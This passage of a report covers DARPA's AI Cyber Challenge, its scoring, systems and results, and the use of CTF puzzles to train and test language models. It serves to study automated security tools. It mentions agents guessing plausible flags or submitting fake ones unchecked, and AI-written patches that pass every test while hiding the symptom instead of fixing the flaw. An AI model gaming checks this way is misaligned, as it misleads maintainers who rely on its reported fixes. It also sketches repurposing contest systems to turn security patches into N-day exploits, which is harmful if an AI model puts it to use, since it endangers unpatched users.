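DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, a US agency for health research. A semifinal in August 2024 reduced 42 teams to seven, and the final began in June 2025. The systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Teams that accepted prize money had to release their systems as open source, as Jeff Diecks explained on the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026).

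Zhang and colleagues, who had the organizers' records and the code for all seven systems, wrote the fullest analysis of the final. Several of these researchers belonged to the winning team or to Kudu Dynamics, which ran the contest, though their analysis also describes the winner's failures.

The organizers prepared 53 challenges, 48 of which counted. Each was a copy of a real open-source project in C or Java. The 24 projects ranged from libexif, a 16,000-line library that reads the data cameras attach to photos, to Wireshark, a network-analysis tool with 4.9 million lines. The organizers hid 63 flaws in them, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Most were new versions of old, publicly known flaws, written so that a language model could not reproduce the answer from its training data.

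The projects used the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. The 48 that counted came with harnesses, small programs that feed inputs to a chosen part of the software. In 16 challenges, a system searched a whole project. In the other 32, it received a set of recent changes and looked for flaws they had introduced, much as a developer checks new code before accepting it.

Teams did not attack each other, which ruled out the bluffs, traps and replayed exploits of 2016. For the final, the organizers dropped the semifinal rule that gave a system credit for a patch only if it had proved the flaw itself. They tested patches against the proofs from all seven teams. They also checked by hand whether each patch fixed the flaw, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winner's patching component.

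### What a patch was worth

A correct proof, usually an input that crashed the program, earned 2 points if submitted immediately, falling to 1 at the deadline. A correct patch earned 6 points if submitted immediately, falling to 3 at the deadline. A system could earn up to 7 more points by correctly linking findings about the same flaw, which saves developers from sorting through them, but it could lose up to 7 for a wrong link. It could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether a warning from a static analyzer, a tool that checks code without running it, was correct.

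Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report on its system, give the score for each challenge as

Score = accuracy × (proofs + patches + assessments + links).

A system earned 2 points for immediately proving a flaw, 8 if it also patched the flaw immediately, and as many as 15 if it added a perfect link. A link that joined only a proof and a patch earned less than the maximum. Shellphish made seven such links and earned 25.3 points for them, or about 3.6 each. A flaw that a system quickly proved, patched and linked was therefore usually worth about 12 points, only 2 of which were for the proof.

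The accuracy multiplier reduced the score of a system that submitted many wrong answers, but not by much. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one right half the time lost 6% of its score, and one right 40% of the time lost 13%. Theori, which submitted many wrong patches, lost 16.3 points this way. Without that loss, it would have beaten Trail of Bits and received $3 million. It finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, and received $1.5 million.

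| Team | Proofs | Patches | Links | Final score | Correct patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 65.1 | 219.4 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 49.8 | 210.7 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 26.4 | 153.7 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 25.3 | 135.9 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
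| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 105.0 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

The final score also includes a few points for assessing warnings. Across all seven teams, proofs accounted for 29% of the points, patches for 42% and links for 26%. All but one of the 99 links involved a patch.

The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proofs, 70.1, but finished sixth because it scored only 14.2 for patches. In 2016, a machine could have come third by doing nothing, but under the AI Cyber Challenge's rules, even a team that was very good at finding flaws did poorly if it failed to deliver repairs.

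A software bug kept 42-b3yond-6ug from submitting most of its patches, so the result does not show that the team was bad at writing them. Diecks, apparently speaking of this team, told OpenSSF's podcast that its system was one of the best at generating patches, but that a late design change had broken the part that submitted them.

### How ATLANTIS combined fuzzing with language models

In AIxCC, language models took over much of symbolic execution's role in Driller, which was to help the fuzzer when it got stuck. Symbolic execution contributed only 1.7% of the results of ATLANTIS, Team Atlanta's winning system, according to *OSS-CRS*.

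ATLANTIS had a language model read a harness, work out what kind of input it expected, and write Python scripts that produced starting inputs for the fuzzers. Six of the seven teams had models write such scripts instead of the inputs themselves, presumably because a script can calculate a length or compress a file exactly. The fuzzers altered these inputs and shared the ones that reached new code. When a check in the program blocked the fuzzers, a model could read the check and write an input that passed it.

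Meanwhile, other agents looked for flaws more directly. They listed suspicious places in the code with help from static analyzers. One agent wrote an input that reached such a place, and another tried to change it so that it triggered the flaw. The agents passed their failed attempts to the fuzzers, which could sometimes turn a near miss into proof of a flaw. The fuzzers also gave the agents inputs that had reached a suspicious place without causing a failure.

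After proving a flaw, ATLANTIS could use eight patching agents of different designs. Each looked for the cause, changed the source code, rebuilt the program, and checked that the proof no longer worked and that the project's own tests still passed. ATLANTIS accepted the first patch that met these conditions. It also checked whether an existing patch already stopped each new proof, because submitting two patches for one flaw lowered its score.

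Although the rules favored repair, the team planned to spend 74% of its model budget on finding flaws and 25% on patching them. The split was reasonable because ATLANTIS patched only flaws it had already proved, but much of the winning system's effort still went into finding flaws, which attackers also want to do.

FuzzingBrain was much simpler. It ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel, without sharing inputs between them. Separately, it tried 23 strategies, each a standalone Python script that used a language model in a different way. To prove a flaw, the model picked a suspicious function, wrote a script to produce a bad input, and used the program's response to improve its next attempt. AI tools had written more than 90% of FuzzingBrain's code. FuzzingBrain scored almost exactly as many points for proofs as Trail of Bits, but only 14 of its 60 counted patches were correct.

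### What the systems added to ordinary tools

The first news reports gave lower success rates than DARPA does now. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reported in August 2025 that the systems had found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. These percentages were based on a total of 70 planted flaws, which Team Atlanta's report also uses. DARPA later corrected the total to 63. Together, the systems had found 54 of these (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). One sentence of the corrected announcement is still misleading because it gives 68% as the share of "the vulnerabilities identified" that the systems patched, which was actually 80%.

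In the semifinal, the figures had been 37% and 25%. The improvement came partly from better language models and partly from a year of work funded with $2 million per finalist, but the results don't show how much each contributed.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much simpler tools could do. They ran plain fuzzing, with no language model, for up to six hours on each harness that led to a planted flaw. They also gave the proofs to two patching tools, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, one of the simpler agents from ATLANTIS. Combining their results with DARPA's totals gives this comparison:

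| | Simpler tools | Contest systems | Only contest systems | Only simpler tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 34 | 54 | 22 | 2 |
| Planted flaws correctly patched | 36 | 43 | 16 | 9 |

The comparison favors the simpler tools because they ran under laboratory conditions, while the contest systems weren't told which harnesses mattered and had to divide their time and money among dozens of challenges. Still, it shows that existing methods could easily find more than half of the planted flaws. The organizers had deliberately put easy-to-find flaws into three of the C projects to test whether systems could patch them and tell them apart.

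The 22 flaws that plain fuzzing missed are better evidence of progress. Fourteen were in Java, where plain fuzzing found only four of the 23 flaws. An input could trigger one flaw in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, only if it contained properly compressed data. Compressed data that a fuzzer alters at random will almost always fail to decompress, but a language model can read the code and write a script that compresses the right content. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that supplied recent changes, which narrowed the model's search. But every system missed two flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, that required several exact cryptographic steps in a row.

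Reliability explained most of the difference in scores. Compiling Wireshark's 47 harnesses took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably contributed to the collapse of both Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems partway through the final. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory, and its system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. ATLANTIS failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for Office files, but kept working on the others. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a system that only applied the simpler tools, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about whose methods were best, as it was in 2016, when Mayhem broke down.

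### Eighteen, 25 or 27 real flaws?

Because the contest used real projects, the systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18 such flaws. The systems had produced patches for 11 of them, all in Java programs. The maintainers of one C project patched one of the other flaws themselves, having discovered it at about the same time as the systems.

Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct real flaws in 10 projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives a third number, 27. Woeste works for OSTIF, which arranges security reviews for open-source projects and oversaw the reporting of these flaws.

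These counts come from different stages of the work. DARPA announced its number when disclosure had barely started, while the 25 come from a later review of the contest's records. The 27 were candidate issues that engineers reproduced before anyone had determined which were security problems. Nobody seems to have matched the three lists flaw by flaw, so part of the difference remains unexplained.

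All three numbers overstate the benefit to users. Some of the 27 turned out not to be security problems. Apache POI, for instance, warns its users to expect any kind of error when it processes a document, so an input that merely causes an error does not count as a flaw. OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the issues, which the project had not yet fixed. Maintainers fixed several others before anyone reported them, and Woeste thinks the contest indirectly helped. Teams had given the projects their new harnesses, and the projects probably used them to find the same bugs.

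In this small but clear case of rediscovery, maintainers found the same flaws within months by running new harnesses, so attackers could probably have found them too.

### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

A program can check that a patch compiles, blocks the input known to trigger the flaw and passes the project's tests. A patch can pass these checks and still leave the flaw open to other inputs, or damage a feature that no test covers. In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues had two experts review every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches wrong (38%), and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%).

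Many of the wrong patches hid a symptom. If a program could loop forever, an agent might cap the number of repetitions without correcting the mistake that caused the loop. One patch for an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colors along the edges of pictures. Another changed where links pointed when a program unpacked an archive, although it only needed to reject dangerous links. A third removed an instruction that freed memory, which stopped a crash but created a memory leak.

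The best contest systems did better. With duplicates counted separately, the organizers rejected 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits'. All 11 of Shellphish's patches were correct, but that is a small number, and Shellphish filtered strictly by fuzzing each patched program for five minutes and waiting at least an hour before submitting. The organizers rejected more than two-thirds of Theori's and FuzzingBrain's patches, mostly in bursts on one or two challenges.

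These rates may be too optimistic for real flaws. *PatchIsland* reports that 28 of the patches the winner's patching component wrote for planted flaws passed the automatic checks, and 27 of those were correct. For flaws that nobody had planted, only 4 of 14 were correct. The second sample is small, but the gap is wide. This is probably because a planted flaw often comes from a small, recent change that a patch can reverse, while a real one may result from the program's design.

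Incorrect patches remained a problem after the contest. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that members of Team Atlanta reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found 20% to 40% of them wrong, although all had passed every automatic check. Choosing the most promising patch from several systems worked at least as well as using the best single system. This lowers the error rate, but a maintainer still has to read the patch.

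Having a person check the results now costs more than running the model. Zhang and colleagues spent $119.53 in model fees to test Claude Code on all 63 planted flaws, with three runs for each, and checking the results took one person a week.

Even so, repair had improved greatly since the general protections of 2016. The AIxCC systems wrote changes to source code that experts accepted as real fixes, some of them a single line and one more than 300 lines long. In three cases, systems patched flaws in a networking program without having proved them, because they detected the same mistake repeated in one long function. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) uses the contest's Java challenges as a benchmark for patching systems.

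The systems submitted their patches after an average of 45 minutes. At the award ceremony, the US deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, said that fixing a flaw in health care took an average of 491 days, compared with 60 to 90 in most other industries. Writing patches faster does little to shorten that delay, because hospitals have to keep their equipment running and often depend on old, specialized devices.

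### What happened to the released systems

Four teams released their systems on the day of the results, and the other three followed. But for more than half a year, hardly anyone except their builders could use them. ATLANTIS needed over 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage in a Microsoft cloud environment that the organizers had since shut down. Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, was an exception because it had a version that runs on a laptop.

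Members of Team Atlanta therefore built OSS-CRS, a free framework that runs parts of different systems on an ordinary computer. Adapting each part took one person between one and just over four days. In a first trial, the framework searched eight open-source projects for up to 24 hours each on one 32-core machine, with model fees capped at $50 per project, or $400 in total. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious.

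The first version of OSS-CRS included three of ATLANTIS's flaw-finding components but none of its eight patching agents. For repair, the developers wrote a new component around Claude Code. Although they later added MultiRetrieval from ATLANTIS, the contest's patching work was evidently easier to replace with a general coding agent than its flaw-finding work.

OSS-CRS is now a project of the Open Source Security Foundation. Team Atlanta has used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP. Maintainers had fixed nine of these and were working on eight more when Woeste wrote.

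FuzzingBrain's builders had reported more flaws than that by February 2026. Their own record lists 62 in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. The system's method has changed since the contest. A language model now writes new harnesses for code that nobody has fuzzed much, and ordinary fuzzers run them, typically for more than 20 hours. One flaw was in simdutf, a text-conversion library used by Node.js, which runs many web services. The maintainers fixed it and released a new version.

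The totals mix serious flaws with minor ones. FuzzingBrain lists six fixes for CUPS, the printing software on many Linux computers, but judging by their names, two of them corrected mistakes in testing code, which would not have exposed users. The builders put their rate of false reports below 5%. The 19 unconfirmed reports may be mistakes or may still be waiting for an answer.

The team 42-b3yond-6ug has also reported 12 flaws in or around the Linux kernel and ten in other programs. Together, FuzzingBrain's and Team Atlanta's reports led to about 45 fixes in real software, which is by any count more than the final produced. These fixes are the best evidence that the contest helped defenders, though continued funding also contributed. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside $200,000 per team to get the technology into important software.

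Maintainers' reactions have been mostly good. CUPS's maintainers thanked FuzzingBrain for its patches and for extending the project's tests. Others found it too aggressive when a team's first contact was an AI-written patch, so the teams discussed reporting the problem first and attaching the patch as a suggestion. Many maintainers already receive more AI-written reports than they can check. In most of these cases, the builders ran their own systems and sent the results to maintainers. There is little public evidence yet that open-source projects routinely run a complete contest system themselves.

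Cost is one obstacle. DARPA put the average at about $152 per "competition task" and compared it with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Its announcement does not define a task, and the figure is hard to reconcile with what the teams spent. The seven teams spent about $355,000 on 53 challenges, or roughly $960 per team for each challenge. The top three teams spent between $1,600 and $3,300 for each correct patch, including the cost of finding the flaws and of all failed attempts. According to figures from Trail of Bits (2025), Team Atlanta, which had the most expensive system, spent $263 per point, compared with $181 for Trail of Bits and $151 for Theori.

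A large company could easily afford this, unlike a volunteer who maintains a small library. The OSS-CRS trial suggests that most of the expense came from the contest's scale and deadlines, and that a patient user can get some of the benefit for far less.

### What an attacker could take from the code

None of the systems had to write a working exploit, so most of what they produced for C programs does no more than crash the program. An attacker would still have to turn that crash into an exploit, which the machines of 2016 often failed to do, even on a much simpler operating system.

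For many Java flaws, proving the flaw leaves an attacker less to do. By the organizers' classification, ten of the 23 planted Java flaws let an input run a command, access files it should not, or make the program contact another computer. Proving one of these means making the program do much of what an attacker would want. The attacker would still need a way to deliver the input to a real system, but would not have to defeat memory protections.

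Systems built for the challenges based on recent changes would also be easy to use for offense. An attacker could give a system that finds flaws introduced by a change a security patch in reverse, treating the unpatched version as the new one, and get a proof of vulnerability for an N-day, a publicly known flaw that some users haven't patched. Nobody seems to have published a test of a contest system used this way, but it would require little new code. Recent changes were also where language models gave the systems their largest advantage over plain fuzzing.

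The remaining parts mainly help defenders, because an intruder has no use for a program that writes patches, checks that a project's tests still pass or groups reports for a maintainer. In ATLANTIS, the winning system, these parts had about a quarter of the planned model budget, so by that rough measure most of the system could serve either side. *OSS-CRS* argues that releasing such tools shifts the balance toward defense because they supply patches along with proofs. But an attacker can switch off the patching and use the rest, so the argument holds only where a maintainer runs the tool first or receives its results before an attacker runs it.

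Zhang and colleagues also warn that someone could adapt the systems to write exploits, or use the proofs of real flaws before patches reach users. To limit the second risk, the organizers used coordinated disclosure with a 90-day deadline.

No public report seems to describe an attack that used any of the released systems. This is only weak evidence that no such attack happened, since victims rarely learn how an attacker found a flaw. But there is good reason to expect little misuse of the code. The fuzzers were already free, and FuzzingBrain's strategies are short scripts that call commercial language models, which have since become much better at finding flaws. A capable attacker could write similar scripts or have a model write them.

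The published results may be more useful to an attacker than the code. In February 2026, FuzzingBrain's public page listed five unfixed flaws in BlueZ, the standard Bluetooth software for Linux, and named the part of the program where each one was.

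## How did hacking contests come to be used to train and test language models?

In the AI Cyber Challenge, programs tested every patch automatically, but the organizers also checked by hand whether it fixed the flaw. An ordinary capture-the-flag (CTF) contest needs no check by hand, because a program compares the secret string a player submits with the correct one. This made CTF puzzles convenient for AI researchers, who have used them to train and test language models. By 2026, models could solve most easy and medium puzzles, and contest scores had become a poorer measure of skill for both models and people.

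### Why the puzzles suit machine learning

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) calls CTFs the de facto benchmark for AI agents in security. Researchers can easily tell whether an agent has solved a puzzle, and they can run the puzzles in a closed environment and repeat the experiment. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) points out that the puzzles are also small. A typical one is a single program or a 200-line encryption scheme, while the systems that professional testers examine can have millions of lines of code.

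Players often publish their solutions, called write-ups. Models can learn from these, but old puzzles then become less reliable as tests, since a model may repeat a published solution to a puzzle it could not have solved. Tang and colleagues reduced this risk by using 17 puzzles written for their own event.

Contests also record how long people take to solve puzzles. Hack The Box, a company that runs online contests, rates a puzzle's difficulty by the median participant's time from first opening it to submitting the flag. Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, used such times to estimate a "time horizon", the time people typically need for tasks at which AI succeeds 50% of the time. They estimated a horizon of about an hour for March 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models with human experts and also calculates a stricter horizon, based on an 80% success rate. In February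 2026 it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

The time people take to solve a puzzle is only a rough guide to its difficulty for agents, because Tang and colleagues found that some puzzles that were hard for people were easy for agents, and the reverse. A flag also proves only that an agent has the answer, not how the agent got it. One entrant in a 2025 contest had to write instructions to stop an agent from guessing plausible flags. According to Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, CSAW, a student-run contest, gives its AI entrants no points for a flag unless their logs record the steps that led to it.

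### From contest archives to benchmarks

Researchers turn an old contest into a benchmark by packing each puzzle, and any server it needs, into a container, an isolated environment that starts in the same state every time. A language model agent receives the puzzle's description and files. It plans a step, runs a command and reads the output, then repeats this until it submits the right flag or reaches its limit on turns or spending. The usual score is the share of puzzles solved.

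InterCode-CTF, from 2023, has 100 puzzles from picoCTF, a Carnegie Mellon contest aimed at high-school students. NYU CTF Bench has 200 puzzles from CSAW, at roughly university level. Cybench has 40 harder tasks and divides them into subtasks, which show how far an agent got before it failed.

The first scores were low partly because researchers had not yet learned to build good agents, so they were weak evidence that models lacked the skills being tested. Petrov and Volkov cite an early top score of 40% on InterCode-CTF, which they and two colleagues raised to 92% in five weeks of work on the agent. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported that models succeeded on 5% of its buffer-overflow tests, which involve writing past the end of a space in memory, and 24% of its advanced memory-corruption tests. Google's Project Zero reached 100% and 76% on these tests with straightforward changes to the agent.

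By 2026 the best models could solve almost all short hacking puzzles. The testing company Irregular gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 22 short tasks, and the model solved 20 of them at least once (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Its average success rate was 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion. These tasks differ from those in older benchmarks, so the scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

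### Puzzles as training material

Researchers use contest puzzles to train models as well as to test them. Xi and colleagues describe three training methods. One group built CTF-Dojo, a collection of puzzles in containers, and trained models on records of agents working through them. Another trained models on write-ups and simulated records, so nobody had to run the puzzles. A third generated new cryptography puzzles and had a model learn by trial and error, using a method called GRPO.

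GRPO suits puzzles with a flag especially well. The model attempts the same puzzle several times, and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ, which in the simplest case is 1 for the right flag and 0 otherwise. The program then calculates

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

and adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a positive A. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Useful puzzles therefore have to be neither too easy nor too hard, and as a model improves, its developer needs new ones. An old contest archive soon runs out, which probably explains part of the demand for generated tasks.

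The large laboratories' practices are harder to establish. The best public evidence is still Bugcrowd's job advertisement, which named three AI developers as users of its training environments. The environments work on the same principle as a contest, but the advertisement does not show which released models were trained in them or how much the training helped.

Write-ups may also reach models through ordinary training on web pages. Experienced players told Include Security that puzzles about symmetric ciphers, for which few write-ups exist, had remained harder for AI to solve than most. This is consistent with models having learned from write-ups, though these puzzles may be harder for other reasons.

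### AI agents against human teams

Live contests provide new puzzles and people to compare the agents with.

| Contest | Field | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, March 2025 | 403 teams, 20 puzzles | 19 solved, 20th place |
| Cyber Apocalypse, March 2025 | 8,129 teams, 62 puzzles | 20 solved, 859th place |
| NeuroGrid, November 2025 | 1,493 teams, 36 puzzles | 32 solved, with human oversight |
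| Tang and colleagues' university contest | 95 participants, 17 puzzles | 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for 2nd place |
| Codegate final, July 2026 | General division | 18th place |

Petrov and Volkov organized the first of these with Hack The Box, over 48 hours and with $7,500 in prizes. To make it easy for agents to take part, they used only puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), which an agent could solve without contacting another machine. They chose puzzles hard enough that they expected their own older agent to solve about half of the 20, but four of the seven AI entries solved 19. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that five of eight AI entries did so. The best agent placed in the top 5% of all 403 registered teams, but 245 of those teams solved nothing. Among the teams that solved at least one puzzle, it placed in the top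 13%.

Extra engineering made little difference to the number of puzzles solved. The winning agent's developers spent about 500 hours designing it and another entrant spent 17, yet both agents solved 19 puzzles. Palisade's entry, an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code, came 21st. A week later, at Cyber Apocalypse, about two-thirds of the puzzles required contact with other machines, which Palisade's setup was not designed for. Its Claude Code entry solved five of 62 and came 2,496th.

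Anthropic also entered Claude in the AI vs. Humans event, but started late. Anthropic calculated that if Claude had begun on time, it would have placed 22nd of 161 teams and kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes. In an Airbnb contest lasting several days, Claude solved nearly half the puzzles.

CSAW's organizers wanted to know how much of the work the AI was doing. Their score for puzzles is

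S = 100 × (total weight of the puzzles solved) / (total weight of all puzzles),

but in 2025 it made up only 30% of a team's result. Creativity counted for 50% and the presentation for 20%. In the main track, 17 teams that directed a model step by step solved an average of 2.7 of the 16 puzzles. Two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and three that combined the approaches averaged 7.7. The last two groups are tiny and their members may simply have been better engineers. No team of any kind solved the three hardest puzzles about exploiting compiled programs.

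Tang and colleagues' results also suggest that people can limit how well a model performs. They tested four agent designs, each with three Claude models, on the same puzzles that students were solving with an AI assistant. The best combination cost $96.32 and would have placed second in the contest. Students often gave the assistant vague instructions or too little information, while the agents chose their own next steps.

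Pogorelec reported that at NeuroGrid, where people supervised the agents, teams with AI solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was only 1.69. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the ratios partly reflect differences between the teams that used it and those that didn't. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reported that experienced teams benefited from AI and less-skilled teams did worse with it.

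Comparing AI with people then became difficult because so many contestants were using AI. At the BSides San Francisco contest in 2025, only one team came close to solving everything. In 2026, 16 teams solved every puzzle, and the top ten had automated the whole process. The winners ran several models in parallel, with another model passing useful discoveries between them. Include Security's player, who came fifth competing alone in 2025, estimated that they would have come about 75th in 2026 without AI.

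AI contributed to the human success at Codegate. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, attributed victory in the Seoul contest to combining several AI models. In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for companies' security teams, 17 of the top 25 teams included AI agents. Accounts registered to agents submitted only 4.2% of the flags there, but that figure would not include anyone who used a model through a personal account.

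As of April 2026, agents still could not solve most puzzles without help at the hardest contests, such as DEF CON. Models released since then are considerably stronger.

### Do contest scores predict success against real systems?

Irregular tested two successive OpenAI models on short tasks and real targets. The real targets were current software and hardware with no planted flaws. For these, Irregular set a goal such as running a command on the device.

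| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks of finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems, no planted flaw | 15% (34 of 226) | 38% (86 of 226) |

The model that did better on the puzzles also did better on real systems, which is some evidence that the skill carries over. But the gap was much smaller on the short tasks. The models scored nearly the same in the first two rows, while Astra solved two and a half times as many of the real challenges. Once a model solves almost every puzzle, its score can hardly rise, however much its ability grows.

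Irregular had also sorted the real challenges by how hard it expected them to be. Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, while Sol's rate was about the same across those three categories. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". So human judgments of difficulty, which work fairly well for contests, were a poor guide to how often the models would succeed.

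Some of Astra's successes involved previously unknown flaws. One allowed an attacker with network access to run commands on a server through a widely used open-source database. Another let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them on an up-to-date phone. A third was in a browser, but Astra exploited it with the browser's sandbox turned off, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

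AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks on which an agent must carry out a whole attack. It built the hardest one, Zero Energy, without planting a route to the goal. AISI (2026) reported in December that Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while Sol, which had done well on short tasks, always failed. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start.

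Include Security argued in April 2026 that a big gap remained between solving CTFs and professional testing. Two of its reasons were that real systems are much larger and that nobody has prepared a path to the answer. Both have become weaker since the summer's models began finding flaws under those conditions. Its other reasons still hold. A professional tester has no flag to confirm that a suspected flaw matters to the client. For example, data that looks badly protected may be public on purpose, and a tester has to know the business to tell. A tester also has to stay within the systems the client agreed to, and contests give little practice in that because the worst penalty is usually disqualification.

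This second group of limits affects attackers less than defenders. A criminal does not have to write a report or stay within agreed limits. High contest scores may therefore better indicate how useful a model is to an intruder than how useful it is to a company's security team.

### Most of the tests score attack

Eight of ten tests and test collections that researchers have used for language models reward finding or exploiting flaws: InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench, Cybench, the memory tests in CyberSecEval 2, Irregular's three sets and AISI's ranges. The ninth, the AI Cyber Challenge, scored both patches and proofs that a flaw existed. The tenth, a set of Java tasks taken from that challenge, scores only patching.

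The ratio exaggerates the imbalance in the field as a whole, because most of the ten tests come from work on CTFs or on the dangers of AI, and researchers also study how to detect and repair flaws separately. CTFs also contain some defensive work, such as forensics puzzles in which players reconstruct events from files, memory and network records. But a model can get a top score on most of these tests without repairing anything.

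Hacking contests supplied hundreds of ready-made attack puzzles with automatic scoring. A comparable set of patching tasks costs much more to score, because experts still have to read the patches that pass every automatic check. If developers train models on tasks that are cheap to score, the models will tend to get better at exploiting flaws faster than at patching them.

Even without contest archives, governments and laboratories would probably have concentrated on attack, because they want to know whether a model could do serious damage. Petrov and Volkov give this reason for their own tests. The archives made such testing cheaper and let it start earlier.

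### What AI has done to contests for people

The best data on human players come from picoCTF, which had 14,286 participants in 2026. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared six years of its records in *Skill or Shortcut?*. The yearly median time before anyone solved a hard puzzle ranged from 40 to 340 minutes between 2021 and 2025, then fell to five minutes in 2026. In 2021, the first team finished 5,150 points ahead of the fiftieth, but in 2026 all of the top 50 had full marks.

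AI is by far the most likely cause of the fast solutions in 2026, although Kearns and colleagues could not see who was using it and so considered other explanations. The puzzles used the same kinds of flaws as before. Leaked answers normally produce a late burst of solutions from weaker teams, but the fast solutions came from the start.

It is less clear that AI has stopped people from learning. Among players who returned for a second contest before AI tools were common, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. But a player can learn a lot and still fall in rank if everyone else has an AI assistant. The 84% figure also comes only from players who competed in 2021 and returned in 2022, when an expanded beginners' track made the results unusual.

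Some players did not understand what their agents were doing. After being disqualified, several complained to picoCTF's organizers and explained that their agents had found fake flags on websites and submitted them without checking. In Tang and colleagues' contest, many beginners repeated the same request, hoping for a better answer. Others with little or no experience used the assistant to learn concepts they lacked, then solved puzzles they could not have solved otherwise.

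The loss may be greater for ambitious players. In *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a former member of a top-ten international team describes contests as a ladder that let beginners see themselves improve and earn places on better teams. If automated teams fill the top of the scoreboard, beginners have a strong reason to use AI before they develop the instincts it replaces. The former player also warns that contest results have become less useful for recruiting. Companies and governments have long used contests to find talent, so this would weaken one of the main ways contests have affected both attack and defense.

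*CTFs and AI* reports that 80% of players who gave feedback on the Ph0wn contest in 2026 held no grudge against AI, although people who had already given up on CTFs would not have been there to answer.

Organizers are trying several remedies. The Kalmar contest let teams that declared little use of AI appear on a separate scoreboard without prizes, while RITSEC banned language models and strictly enforced the ban (*ritsec 2026*). The security company OtterSec has set aside $100,000 for new formats. Debono, in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, proposes puzzles in which teams are ranked by how well they do instead of whether they finish. In one trial, teams took apart a shooting game and built bots to beat each other at it.

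Organizers could also return to contests in which teams attack each other and defend their own services, as in DARPA's 2016 final, so that patching counts toward the score again. Debono thinks such contests help but often reward preparation and tricks more than good patches, much as that final did.

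## When does finding flaws automatically help defenders more than attackers?

A language model trained on contest puzzles to find flaws will find them for anyone who runs it. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on how many flaws the software has, how likely attackers are to find the same ones, how quickly vendors write patches and users install them, and how quickly attackers can turn a published patch into an attack on users who haven't installed it. Finding a flaw before the software's release almost always helps defenders. Finding one after release can do more harm than good if attackers would probably never have found it and users are slow to install the patch.

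### When a patch causes more harm than the flaw

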